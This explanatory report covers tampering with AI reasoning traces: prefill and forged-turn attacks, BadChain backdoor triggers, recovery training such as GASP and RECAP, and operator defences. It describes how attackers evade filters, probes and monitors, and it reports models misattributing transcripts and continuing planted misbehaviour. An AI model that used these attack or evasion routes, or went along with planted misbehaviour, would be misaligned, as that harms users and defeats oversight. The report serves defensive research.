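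When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the planted turn was an apology for not knowing about a software tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told only to continue, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the strange reply.

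A model that flags a turn as suspicious may not be able to identify which part is false. Sonnet 4 identified only one of the four planted sentences in the LangChain reply. Opus 4.6 was the best at detecting planted turns but among the worst at locating planted sentences. With an alarm from such a model, the shop would know to review the case but not which line to correct.

### Misleading cues in agent transcripts

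Agent transcripts give a model more evidence about who wrote them, but much of it is misleading. Wang and colleagues collected transcripts of programming tasks, other agent tasks and ordinary chats from six models, then asked models whether they had written the transcripts they were shown.

The results depended heavily on the setting and the question. With one wording, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80% on programming transcripts and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2's was 41% and 74%. Asking Opus to reason first lowered its accuracy on programming transcripts to 52%, although reasoning had helped it greatly in the preference tests. An operator can't assume a question that works on one kind of trace will work on another.

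Task outcome also distorted the answers. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake, disowning most of its own successful work. A model that tends to disown failures could blame an outsider for an ordinary error, or accept a tampered trace because the task seemed to go well.

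Hidden formatting was another false cue. Inspect, the software that ran the tests, had added identifier tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The tags weren't visible in Inspect's transcript viewer, but they were visible to Opus 4.5, which cited them as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing them changed its attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. Software that saves and reloads an agent's sessions could leave similar tags on traces that nobody has tampered with.

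Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an agent had already done something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus had written itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own. Recognising planted misbehaviour can also distort safety evaluations that rely on prefills, because the model may act better than it would after misbehaving on its own.

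### How many alarms would be correct?

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose the shop checks 1,000 traces, 10 of which someone has altered. One detector catches 35% of altered traces and raises no false alarms, like Opus 4.5 under the standard question. Another catches 95% but also flags 5% of genuine traces, slightly more than the rate implied for Opus under the strongest questioning:

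| | 35% detection, no false alarms | 95% detection, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Altered traces caught | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Altered traces missed | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 100% | 16% |

If *π* is the share of traces that someone has altered, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

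For the more sensitive detector, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%. Lowering its false-alarm rate to 3% would raise that share to only 24%.

The better choice depends on what the shop does with an alarm. If every missed case costs $900, the more sensitive detector saves an extra $5,400 but produces 55.5 more alarms. That detector is worth using if a person can review each alarm for less than about $97. If the software automatically blocks every flagged refund, it will mistakenly stop about 50 genuine cases in each 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to an external program that checks the trace.

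The estimate of no false alarms is also uncertain. If Wang and colleagues tested one untampered response for each of Opus's 652 stable preferences, finding no false alarms would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. At that rate, the shop could get four or five false alarms from its 990 genuine traces, more than the 3.5 altered traces the detector catches. If the attacker copied the model's style as well as the researchers did, detection would drop to 6%, and the shop would catch fewer than one of the 10 altered traces.

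## Can training make a model recover from tampered reasoning?

A model that recovers from a planted error gives the right answer even if it never reports the tampering, so developers can train for recovery directly. Such training matters most for open-weight models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) note in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that these models depend mainly on internal safeguards, while closed models typically rely on external ones.

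### Why ordinary training leaves a gap

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the notation used earlier, training tries to raise

Σᵣ p(r | q) · P(correct | q, r)

The sum weights each trace by how likely the model is to write it, so the model gets little practice at reaching the right answer from a trace r′ that it almost never writes. For example, if the refund agent has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of misreading the delivery date on each attempt, there is a 61% chance that this mistake never appears in 5,000 training attempts.

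Models learn some self-correction because their own reasoning traces contain errors. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) calls this largely a byproduct of rewarding correct answers. The paper is the primary source for Promptfoo's *Adversarial Context Reasoning Brittleness*, an entry in a catalogue of model vulnerabilities.

Li and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school maths questions. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on all four attempts. They cut short one of its correct traces, had GPT-5 replace roughly the next tenth with a plausible but misleading passage, and let the model continue. Accuracy fell to between 12.4% and 14.7%.

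That is far below the near-perfect recovery von Recum and colleagues found for most edits. GPT-5 wrote these passages to mislead and to fit their surroundings, which may make them harder to reject than a simple wrong step. The studies also used different problems and settings, which may explain part of the difference.

The new figures don't support Promptfoo's claim that stronger reasoning models are more susceptible, since the smallest models scored 12.4% and 14.3% and the largest scored 14.7%. The claim comes from Li and Goyal's earlier tests, in which some strong models recovered poorly.

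### Practising on planted errors

The proposed remedy, GASP, trains one model in two roles. As the "polluter", it rewrites a passage of a correct trace and earns a reward if the final answer comes out wrong. As the "agent", it continues from the rewritten passage and earns a reward if the answer comes out right. The agent's instructions contain no warning about errors. As the agent improves, the polluter has to make its changes more misleading.

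This runs into a difficulty at the start, when the agent almost never recovers. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same task and gives attempt *i* the score

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

where *R* is the reward and sd its standard deviation across the group. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. With a 1% chance of recovery and 16 attempts, only 15% of groups contain a success:

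1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15

Raising the chance of recovery to 10% raises that share to 81%. Li and colleagues do this by showing the model the correct and corrupted passages side by side and asking it to write a short repair. They then train it to produce that repair when it sees only the corrupted passage. The table shows accuracy after a misleading passage:

| Model | Before training | Two-part training alone | With GPT-5's repairs | With the model's own repairs |
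|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 52.7% | 95.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 56.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 66.9% | 98.7% |

GPT-5's repairs helped less, even though GPT-5 is a much stronger model. The smaller models were unlikely to write such repairs themselves, so imitating them required larger weight changes and taught recovery less efficiently.

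The training also made the four models better at finding and explaining the first error in someone else's maths solution, although it never rewarded them for doing so. Their success rates rose from between 12% and 18% before training to between 87% and 95% afterwards.

### RECAP: starting from unsafe reasoning

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends recovery training from mathematics, where wrong answers are easy to score, to safety. To measure the problem first, the researchers gave four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning about harmful requests. The average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%.

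Their method, RECAP, works as follows:

1. Choose half of the safety prompts. Some are harmful requests, and others are harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse, such as how to kill a Python process.
2. Write a flawed fragment of up to 500 words for each. A harmful request gets reasoning from a weakly safeguarded model, and a harmless one gets reasoning from a model trained to refuse too much.
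3. Put the fragment at the start of the trace and let the model continue 16 times.
4. Reward only the final answer, for being safe or for helping with the harmless request.
5. Update the model on the text it wrote, and leave out the fragment so that the model doesn't learn to produce it.

The objective that training maximises is

J = E[(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ · Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) · Âᵢ)], summed over tokens *t* after the fragment

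E is the average over prompts, Âᵢ is the score defined above, and *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote across the group. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current model's probability of writing a token divided by the model's probability of writing it at the time of the attempt. Clipping this ratio at 0.8 and 1.28 limits how far one update can move the model. For a prompt without a fragment, the same formula applies from the first token of the attempt.

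The training set had 5,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were mathematics problems with no planted text. Flawed fragments therefore appeared in about a fifth of the whole set. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same prompts with ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Model and training | Safe, plain request | Safe, planted reasoning | Safe, jailbreak prompts | Helpful on harmless requests | Competition maths |
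|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% | 82.2% |
| Llama 8B, RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 91.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 14B, original | 68.7% | 49.2% | 34.4% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 14B, ordinary | 99.0% | 80.5% | 77.6% | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen 14B, RECAP | 99.0% | 98.1% | 91.7% | 96.8% | 90.0% |

After ordinary training, both models answered almost all plain requests safely, but they still gave unsafe answers about a fifth of the time when reasoning was planted. Testing only plain requests would not have revealed this weakness. RECAP cut the rate of unsafe answers with planted reasoning to under 2%. It also prevented the loss of helpfulness that ordinary training caused in the Llama model.

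GPT-4o judged most of the safety results. Three people rescored 250 responses and rated 92.8% of RECAP's as safe, compared with 82.0% for ordinary training. Both figures are close to GPT-4o's for the same responses.

Recovery did not slow the models much. The Qwen model's total output was about as long as after ordinary training, though its traces were slightly longer on safety questions and shorter on mathematics questions.

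The planted reasoning has to be flawed for this training to work. When the researchers used safe reasoning instead, the model ended up less safe than after ordinary training, probably because it could earn the reward by following the fragment. When every harmful prompt came with a flawed fragment, the model got no practice at starting a safe trace itself, and it scored lower on safety than when an intermediate share of those prompts had one. Fragments of 700 words led to worse safety and helpfulness than fragments of 500 words.

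### Thought Purity and poisoned prompts

A similar approach had much less effect on an attack through the prompt. *Thought Purity* (Xue, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defended against BadChain, which puts worked examples containing a trigger (a short string of symbols) and a false reasoning step into the system prompt. When the trigger appears in a user's question, the model copies the false step into its own trace.

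BadChain works at run time through a misleading prompt, so it isn't trace tampering in the strict sense. Xue and colleagues also discuss training-time backdoors, such as poisoned instruction data and reversed preference labels, but they don't test the defence against them.

The defence rewards correct answers and also rewards the model for marking suspicious input and enclosing harmful steps in special tags. Its benefit appears in a "cure rate", the share of the lost accuracy that the defence restores:

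cure rate = (accuracy with defence − accuracy under attack) / (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack)

On school maths, the attack reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy from 77.0% to 49.3%. The defence raised it to 52.9%, recovering 13% of the lost accuracy. Across two reasoning models and four sets of questions, the defence recovered between 1% and 14% of the loss. Training that rewarded only the answer and its format lowered accuracy under attack in seven of the eight cases.

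The attack's location may explain part of the contrast with GASP and RECAP. Developers train models to follow the system prompt and learn from examples in it, so a model has to override normally correct behaviour to resist BadChain. A model trained to recover from bad traces may therefore still follow bad examples in its instructions.

### Does the model only learn familiar patterns?

A model could learn to recognise the kind of fragment it saw in training without learning to check reasoning in general. RECAP's main test doesn't rule this out, because the training and test fragments came from two sizes of the same model family. The researchers therefore trained a Qwen3-4B model on fragments from a Llama model. This model gave safe answers to 99.7% of the harmful requests with planted reasoning, the same as when its training fragments came from a Qwen model.

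RECAP also helped against three jailbreak methods that were not used in training and that change only the prompt. For the Llama model, the share of safe answers rose from 52–63% to 79–85% on requests disguised as code, from 61% to 84% on rewritten requests, and from 71% to 88% on prompts with an optimised suffix.

The timing of recovery is further evidence that the model has learned more than how to spot where a planted fragment ends. In responses to planted reasoning, 69% of the first signs of reconsideration came after the first quarter of the text the model wrote. A model that had only learned to spot the end of the fragment would probably react sooner.

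GASP's results transferred from competition problems to school maths, and from the model's own corruptions to GPT-5's. But Li and colleagues trained and tested with edits at the same four points, which were the start of the trace and 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Their main results don't show whether the model recovers equally well from edits elsewhere, such as in the last line.

It is even less clear whether the training would transfer to facts that a model has to look up, such as the refund agent's delivery date. A developer could plant false dates in training and reward correct decisions. This should encourage the agent to check the order again, but neither study trained agents to do this.

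### Can an attacker adapt?

Wang and colleagues found that models detected much less tampering when the inserted text copied their style. This tactic should help an attacker less against a model trained with GASP, because the model writes the corrupted training passages itself, in its own style. At test time, the trained models also recovered from corrupted passages written by GPT-5, which they would have been less likely to write themselves.

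Peng, Chen and colleagues designed two attacks on the recovery process. One replaced the whole trace and closed it, so the model had to answer without any reasoning of its own. Models trained with RECAP still answered 98.1% and 96.5% of requests safely, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary training. RECAP must therefore have changed how the models answer as well as how they continue a trace.

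In the other attack, the attacker let the model recover, told it to ignore the discussion so far, and inserted the fragment again. After three rounds, the safety score had fallen from 98.7% to 97.4% with RECAP training and from 79.2% to 69.7% with ordinary training.

These attacks vary the position and number of fragments, but unlike *BRAINWASHEDLLM*, they don't search automatically for more effective reasoning. The tests also omit the answer prefix that made planted reasoning so effective against DeepSeek V4 Flash. RECAP's Llama model still gave unsafe answers 12% of the time when prompts included an optimised suffix, so its near-perfect scores on fixed fragments probably overstate its resistance to a determined attacker.

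### Does distrust make reasoning worse?

The evidence so far suggests that training a model to recover from tampered reasoning does not reduce its accuracy on untouched questions. GASP raised accuracy in school maths by 4.5 to 11.6 percentage points. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain this, because the version without repairs gained only 1.3 to 2.4 points. RECAP scored about a point higher than ordinary training on competition maths. On the harder AIME 2024, it matched ordinary training with the Qwen model and scored 3.3 points higher, or one problem out of 30, with the Llama model.

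The way a model learns to recover can still damage its other abilities. Training on GPT-5's repairs shifted the model's internal representations more than training on the model's own repairs, and caused a larger drop on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. *Seirênes* (2026) tries to avoid such damage by continuing to train on clean questions alongside those with misleading hints. It rewards the source of the hints according to how much they reduce the model's success rate.

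The main tests in the GASP and RECAP papers measure how often a model abandons bad reasoning. Developers also need to know how often it abandons good reasoning, especially when agents pass work to one another. A model that learned to distrust all inherited reasoning could become less accurate on work it receives from other agents, much as the receivers tested by Gong and colleagues became less accurate without correct drafts. Its scores on questions it answers alone might not change.

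### What do developers report about their own models?

Anthropic discusses prefill susceptibility in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has a section on jailbreaks and prefills. The June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, described Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 also more readily continued text in which it had supposedly begun to misbehave on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute saw this too, though Anthropic did not consider it fully novel or actively dangerous. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6.

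Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. An investigator model can write system prompts, simulate tools and prefill the target's turns, and a judge model scores the target on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The score for overall misaligned behaviour therefore mixes sessions with and without prefills, so it doesn't translate directly into an attack success rate. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

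When a developer doesn't disclose how it trained a model, a high score also doesn't establish that the model was trained on tampered traces. In the RECAP experiments, ordinary safety training raised the Llama model's safety under planted reasoning from 45% to 79% without showing it any planted reasoning.

Safeguards outside the model can have the same effect. In Anthropic's browser tests of prompt injection, a related attack, Mythos 5 failed in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and 6.5% with them. Updated safeguards reduced the rate to zero without changing the model's weights. Someone who tested only the finished product would see the zero rate and might credit the model instead of the safeguards.

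Comparing successive models is no more conclusive, because developers change many things at once. Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, check the assessment of Mythos 5 against internal discussions. According to that review, Anthropic had expected some of the regressions to result from decisions to improve other aspects of the model, but the assessment doesn't explain those decisions. To attribute robustness to training on planted reasoning, a developer would have to train two copies of the same starting model on the same prompts, with flawed reasoning planted for only one, and test both without outside safeguards.

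## What can the operator of a deployment check and test?

An operator usually can't retrain the model or change how the provider encrypts reasoning blocks. It does control what text reaches the model and what the model's output can set in motion. Suppose the shop now takes refund requests by email as well as through its website's chat window. The refund agent reads the message, looks up the order and the parcel-tracking page, and hands its finding to the payment agent, which runs on a second model. The table lists the shop's defences roughly in the order that data flows:

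| Defence | Route it closes | Route it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the conversation on the server | Prefills, invented turns and replayed blocks from a customer | Forged reasoning in the customer's own message | Storing every conversation |
| Remove control tokens and reasoning objects | Forged tags and blocks in emails and web pages | Forged reasoning in ordinary words | Damage to honest messages that contain code |
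| Keep provenance records | Edits to saved sessions and memory | False text from an approved source | A log and keys to maintain |
| Drop traces that later steps don't need | Edits to a trace between steps | Edits to the result | Reasoning the next model could have used |
| Sign handoffs | Changes to messages between agents | Errors that enter before signing | Key management and more refusals |
| Recompute critical steps | False facts and conclusions from any route | Errors in the shop's own records | Writing rules that software can check |
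| Limit permissions | None, but it caps the loss | Every route, for actions within the limits | Staff time and slower refunds |

### Building the conversation on the server

The server should keep its own copy of each conversation and accept only new user text from the browser. If a request also contains a system, assistant or reasoning turn, the server should reject it and log the attempt, because the shop's own chat window never sends one.

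*When AI Meets the Web* (2025) identified eight chatbot plugins, used on 8,000 websites, that take the whole message history from the visitor's browser without checking it. Seven of the eight accept forged messages in both the assistant and system roles. None of the affected plugins showed any sign of forgery attempts in the site owner's dashboard.

A shop that can't store conversations can attach an authentication code to the history and verify the code when the browser sends the history back. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom tested checks of this kind on stored history in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026). The checks caught all 126 changes for each model, with no false positives. The paper cites earlier work that reported 2% to 4% extra running time.

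The code must also cover the customer and the conversation, or a customer could return a genuine history from a different conversation. Even then, the customer could return an older version of the same conversation, from before the agent refused the refund. To prevent this, the server has to at least record which version is the latest.

### Removing tokens and reasoning objects

Emails, attachments and web pages should reach the model as plain text inside a single message. The server should remove or escape the special tokens that mark roles, and it should never interpret structured data that a customer has typed. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* describes replayed blocks entering by that route. Tool results need the same treatment.

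Searching for suspicious wording is a weaker measure. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) tested a keyword scanner and a pattern-matching filter on 24 hidden payloads, and each let 15 through (62.5%). The payloads that got through used harmless wording, encoding, split words, look-alike letters or invisible characters. A defence that blocked text based on its source, regardless of its content, let none through.

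In tests by Giovanny and colleagues, classic wording filters also flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. More selective gates, which also checked where the text came from, had no false positives and stopped every instruction in a recognisable format. When the researchers rephrased the instructions without the usual markers, 47.7% to 49.5% got through, about the same as with no gate.

### Keeping provenance records

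A provenance record lists where each piece of text came from and who has changed it. The operator should keep this record outside the text, in a store that the model and its tools can't overwrite. If the record were part of the text, the sender of an email could label their own message as trusted.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) compared the two locations. Agents running on three models received a false warning meant to make them abandon a task. They stopped in 0% to 20% of cases when the text contained forged source tags, similar to the 0% to 27% with truthful tags. They stopped in 93% to 100% of cases when the attacker changed the authoritative record instead. The models hadn't failed, because stopping was the correct response to the changed record. Security against this attack therefore depends heavily on protecting the record.

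A hash chain makes edits to a log visible. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If the clerk changes "refer to the manager" in an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute the next entry's hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested edits at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone caught 90% of them, probably because no later event follows the last one to reveal a change. Adding a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many events into one, raised detection to 100%, with no false positives. The shop should store the latest hash somewhere else, because a clerk who can rewrite the entire log can also recompute the chain.

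Signatures can protect an agent's memory in a similar way. In *SMSR* (2026), checking a signature on every write to memory reduced the success rate of attacks using unsigned entries to zero, while a filter that judged the content left it at 87% to 100%. An attacker with valid credentials, which the clerk in the refund example may well have, could still sign a poisoned entry. A second defence reduced that attacker's success rate from 93–100% to 37.8% when there was one poisoned entry.

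Saved runs can also carry a watermark. *TrajMark* (2026) watermarks coding agents' actions and detected 95.5% to 100% of single edits at the places the watermark covered. This helps only with runs watermarked from the start.

### Dropping traces that later steps don't need

The payment agent needs only the order number, the delivery date with its source, and the decision. If the shop never passes on the refund agent's trace, the clerk can't edit it overnight.

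This defence remains a proposal. The closest measurement comes from Hsu and colleagues' experiment with chains of agents. When the sender passed on only its numerical judgment and confidence, much less outside influence reached the later agents. The experiment tested political opinions and did not involve tampering.

The shop should drop the trace only once the refund agent has finished, because the agent may need it between tool calls. Investigators may need the trace too, so the shop could keep a copy that staff can read but no model receives.

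### Signing handoffs

Encrypting the connection between two agents doesn't protect a message while it waits in a queue. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* therefore recommends signing the message itself and having the receiver verify the signature before acting. SecureFlag's security knowledge base adds timestamps, task identifiers and single-use values. Without them, someone could resend Monday's genuine approval on Tuesday. OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, lists insecure communication between agents among the ten main risks for agentic applications.

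*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) measured what signing achieves. In its system, one model reads a request, two propose settings and a fourth makes the final decision. The first model lists the user's requirements, each as an exact quote and a rule that software can evaluate. Software deletes any item whose quote isn't in the request, signs the list, and later checks the decision against every rule. If the decision breaks a rule, the system tries once to repair it. An invalid signature stops the process.

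The table shows how often Qwen3-8B committed a decision that broke a requirement:

| Situation | Structured message, no check | Checked list, unsigned | Checked list, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Requirement altered between agents | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Tool result announces a false revision | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Final model told the requirement is optional | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
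| Text injected before signing | 79.2% | 41.7% | 37.5% |

Signing made a clear difference only when someone altered the list between agents. In the other rows, the check on the decision produced nearly all of the improvement. The signed list reduced the average over the three attacks in the middle rows from 69.4% to 9.0%.

In the row with the zero, the system almost always refused to act and never completed a correct decision. Anyone able to alter the shop's messages could no longer steal a refund but could still block every refund. When there was no attack, the signed list raised broken requirements on gpt-oss-20b from 2.8% to 11.1%, because the software enforced rules that the model had extracted wrongly.

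Injecting one line before the signature often defeated the scheme, raising the failure rate with signed lists to 63.9% on gpt-oss-20b and 97.2% on Gemma 4 12B. Every failure came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. An extra check before signing blocked all of these failures but also refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests. Correct completions fell by at most 8.3 percentage points, since many of the refused requests would have failed anyway. Chen and colleagues took the check's word lists partly from their own attack templates, so an unfamiliar injection would probably get past it more often.

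Without an attack, the signed version used 51% more tokens than the plain structured message. Most of the extra tokens went to a second checker, which the researchers ran only for comparison. The unsigned list, which had no such checker, used 22% more.

Each agent should have its own signing key, held by the software and never placed in a prompt. If the agents shared one key, the shop couldn't tell which of them had signed a message. Even with separate keys, it may not be possible to tell which agent caused a violation. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), an auditor examines a chain of signed delegations and names every agent that could have caused the violation. If it names two agents and only one was responsible, its precision is 50%.

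### Recomputing critical steps

Before paying a refund, the shop's software should use the order number to look up the delivery date in the courier's records and do its own count of the days since delivery. Here it gets 70, which is over the 30-day limit, so it blocks the refund regardless of what the handoff contains. Software should make the comparison because the receivers in Gong and colleagues' experiment often cited the right evidence and still adopted a wrong draft.

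The closest measurement comes from the study of signed handoffs, in which Chen and colleagues had a software check and a language model judge the same decisions against the same requirements. Of 61 decisions by Qwen3-8B that broke a requirement, the software flagged 78.7% and the judging model flagged 59.0%. On 28 acceptable decisions, the software's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower than the judging model's.

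Both checkers relied on the list that an earlier model had written, so neither was fully independent. When someone altered the requirement in transit on gpt-oss-20b, adding a model that could block decisions left the failure rate unchanged at 83.3%. With a correct, signed list, Qwen3-8B's system committed no decision that broke a requirement in any of the five situations tested. For the shop, these results favour going back to the order record over checking the refund agent's account of it.

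The operator has to check the delivery date against a source that a customer can't edit, because the same parcel-tracking page would only repeat a false date. Recomputation also needs a rule with a definite answer, such as one based on the number of days since delivery. Software can't easily decide whether a photograph shows a camera that arrived broken.

### Limiting permissions

The last defence, for when the others have failed, is to limit what the system can access, decide and do. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, called for enforceable controls of this kind in the announcement of the 2026 list (OWASP, 2026). Third on that list is "excessive agency", which means giving a system more power to act than it needs. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which concerns enforcing such limits while an agent runs.

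In the shop, the refund agent should be able to read orders but not move money. The payment tool should accept only an order number, take the amount from the order, and send it to the card used for the purchase. If refunds above $200 need a manager's approval, forged text alone cannot release a $900 refund. An attacker could still collect $10,000 through 50 refunds of $200, so the shop also needs a daily limit on total refunds.

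Approval helps only if the manager sees the original records, because a summary written by a deceived agent could persuade the manager to approve a harmful action. OWASP lists confident explanations that have this effect as a separate risk.

Permissions can also depend on provenance. *AGATE* (2026) links each action to the sources of its authorisation and its data, and an authorisation can be used up. The method is weaker when agents rewrite an action's parameters or when legitimate text reappears elsewhere, because both make content harder to trace to its source.

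### Can a detector catch forged reasoning?

Forged reasoning in ordinary characters gets past the first two defences. To counter it, the operator can have another model rewrite every email in plain prose before the refund agent reads it. The evidence for this defence is an experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which forged reasoning rarely worked after it was rewritten in plain prose. They were studying why the attack works, so they rewrote text they knew was forged. They didn't test how rewriting affects honest messages or how well it works against an attacker who expects it.

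Rewriting adds a model call to every message, and the rewriting model has to read the attack too. That model may also change "delivered 70 days ago" to "delivered a while ago", so the shop would have to keep the original text for its software checks. A faithful rewrite would also preserve a false delivery date.

Ye and colleagues suggest using an internal probe to compare the role in the tags with the role the probe finds in the model's activations, and raising an alarm if they differ, before the model writes anything. They didn't test this use. Gupta and Tembey later tested an adapted role probe, which had an AUROC of about 0.8 on successful attacks. Giovanny and colleagues cite other probes that exceeded 0.90 at detecting injected text and then triggered a defensive passage at the start of the model's reasoning. Operators can use probes only on models whose activations they can read, which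 excludes models behind a provider's API.

The remaining option is a classifier that reads the trace and stops the agent when the reasoning looks wrong. Like any monitor that reads the trace, it depends on the trace being intact. *BRAINWASHEDLLM* describes circuit breakers of this kind, but they too are only a proposal.

False alarms can make a sensitive test impractical. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports a related detector, based on a behavioural signature, that caught 98% of attacks but also flagged 25% to 58% of harmless activity, depending on the model. If 1% of sessions contained an attack, only about 2% to 4% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

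Attackers who know about a detector can also write text that evades it. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 research in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. In two tests from 2026, rephrased instructions got past the gates in Giovanny and colleagues' study, and fluent policy text without any blacklisted words got past the content filter in *SMSR* every time. Both tests used text prepared in advance. An automated search for text that evades a particular probe or classifier would be a harder test, so the detection rates above are probably optimistic.

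### How to test the whole deployment

The shop should run each test case twice, once clean and once tampered with, keeping the model version and settings the same. Let *b* be the number of cases where only the clean run was right, *c* the number where only the tampered run was right, and *n* the number of cases. The net loss of accuracy is

(b − c) / n

With 200 cases, *b* = 14 and *c* = 2, the loss is 6 percentage points. The exact McNemar test, which Chen and colleagues also use, gives about a 0.4% chance of a split at least that uneven if tampering had no effect. Running the clean cases a second time shows how often decisions change by chance. The cases should include honest customers whom an attacker might want the agent to refuse.

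An operator needs to test each route alone and then in combination with others. In the experiments by Brůna and colleagues, a tester who tried planted reasoning only without an output prefix would have concluded that it was harmless. Planted text, replayed blocks, forged reasoning and altered handoffs make 16 combinations, including the one with no attack. A small team could start with the clean runs, each route alone, and the combinations that one attacker could realistically manage.

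The tests should cover every endpoint the deployment can reach, including compatibility endpoints and any backup model that takes over during a failure. For example, Gemini 3 rejected prefills at one endpoint but continued them at another. An endpoint may also accept a supplied turn and ignore it, so the tester has to check the output as well as the error code.

The shop can count successful actions from its payment records. Judging text usually requires another model, and people should check a sample of that model's verdicts from every condition, including verdicts of failure. Brůna and colleagues rescored only one of their 18 conditions, which gives little evidence about the other 17.

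A result of zero also needs care. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no hits in three of the six conditions in that study, each with 100 requests. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

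Zero successes in 100 attempts therefore still allow a true rate of about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 23 emails has an even chance of at least one success. More attempts lower the limit, which is roughly 3/*n*:

| Attempts with no success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The attempts have to be different enough to count separately. Sending 20 emails five times each gives 100 runs, but if repeats of an email always have the same outcome, the limit is 14%. The limit also rises if the judge misses successes. If it catches only 80% of them, zero detected successes in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.7%. The calculation covers only attacks like those in the test, so it gives no limit for an attacker who has found a better method.

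The shop should repeat the tests whenever the model, the system prompt, the tools or the provider's API changes. A newer model isn't always safer, as Mythos 5's results on prefills showed. The shop can keep the old cases to compare versions, and add new attacks each time so that a model is less likely to pass only because it has learned the familiar ones.
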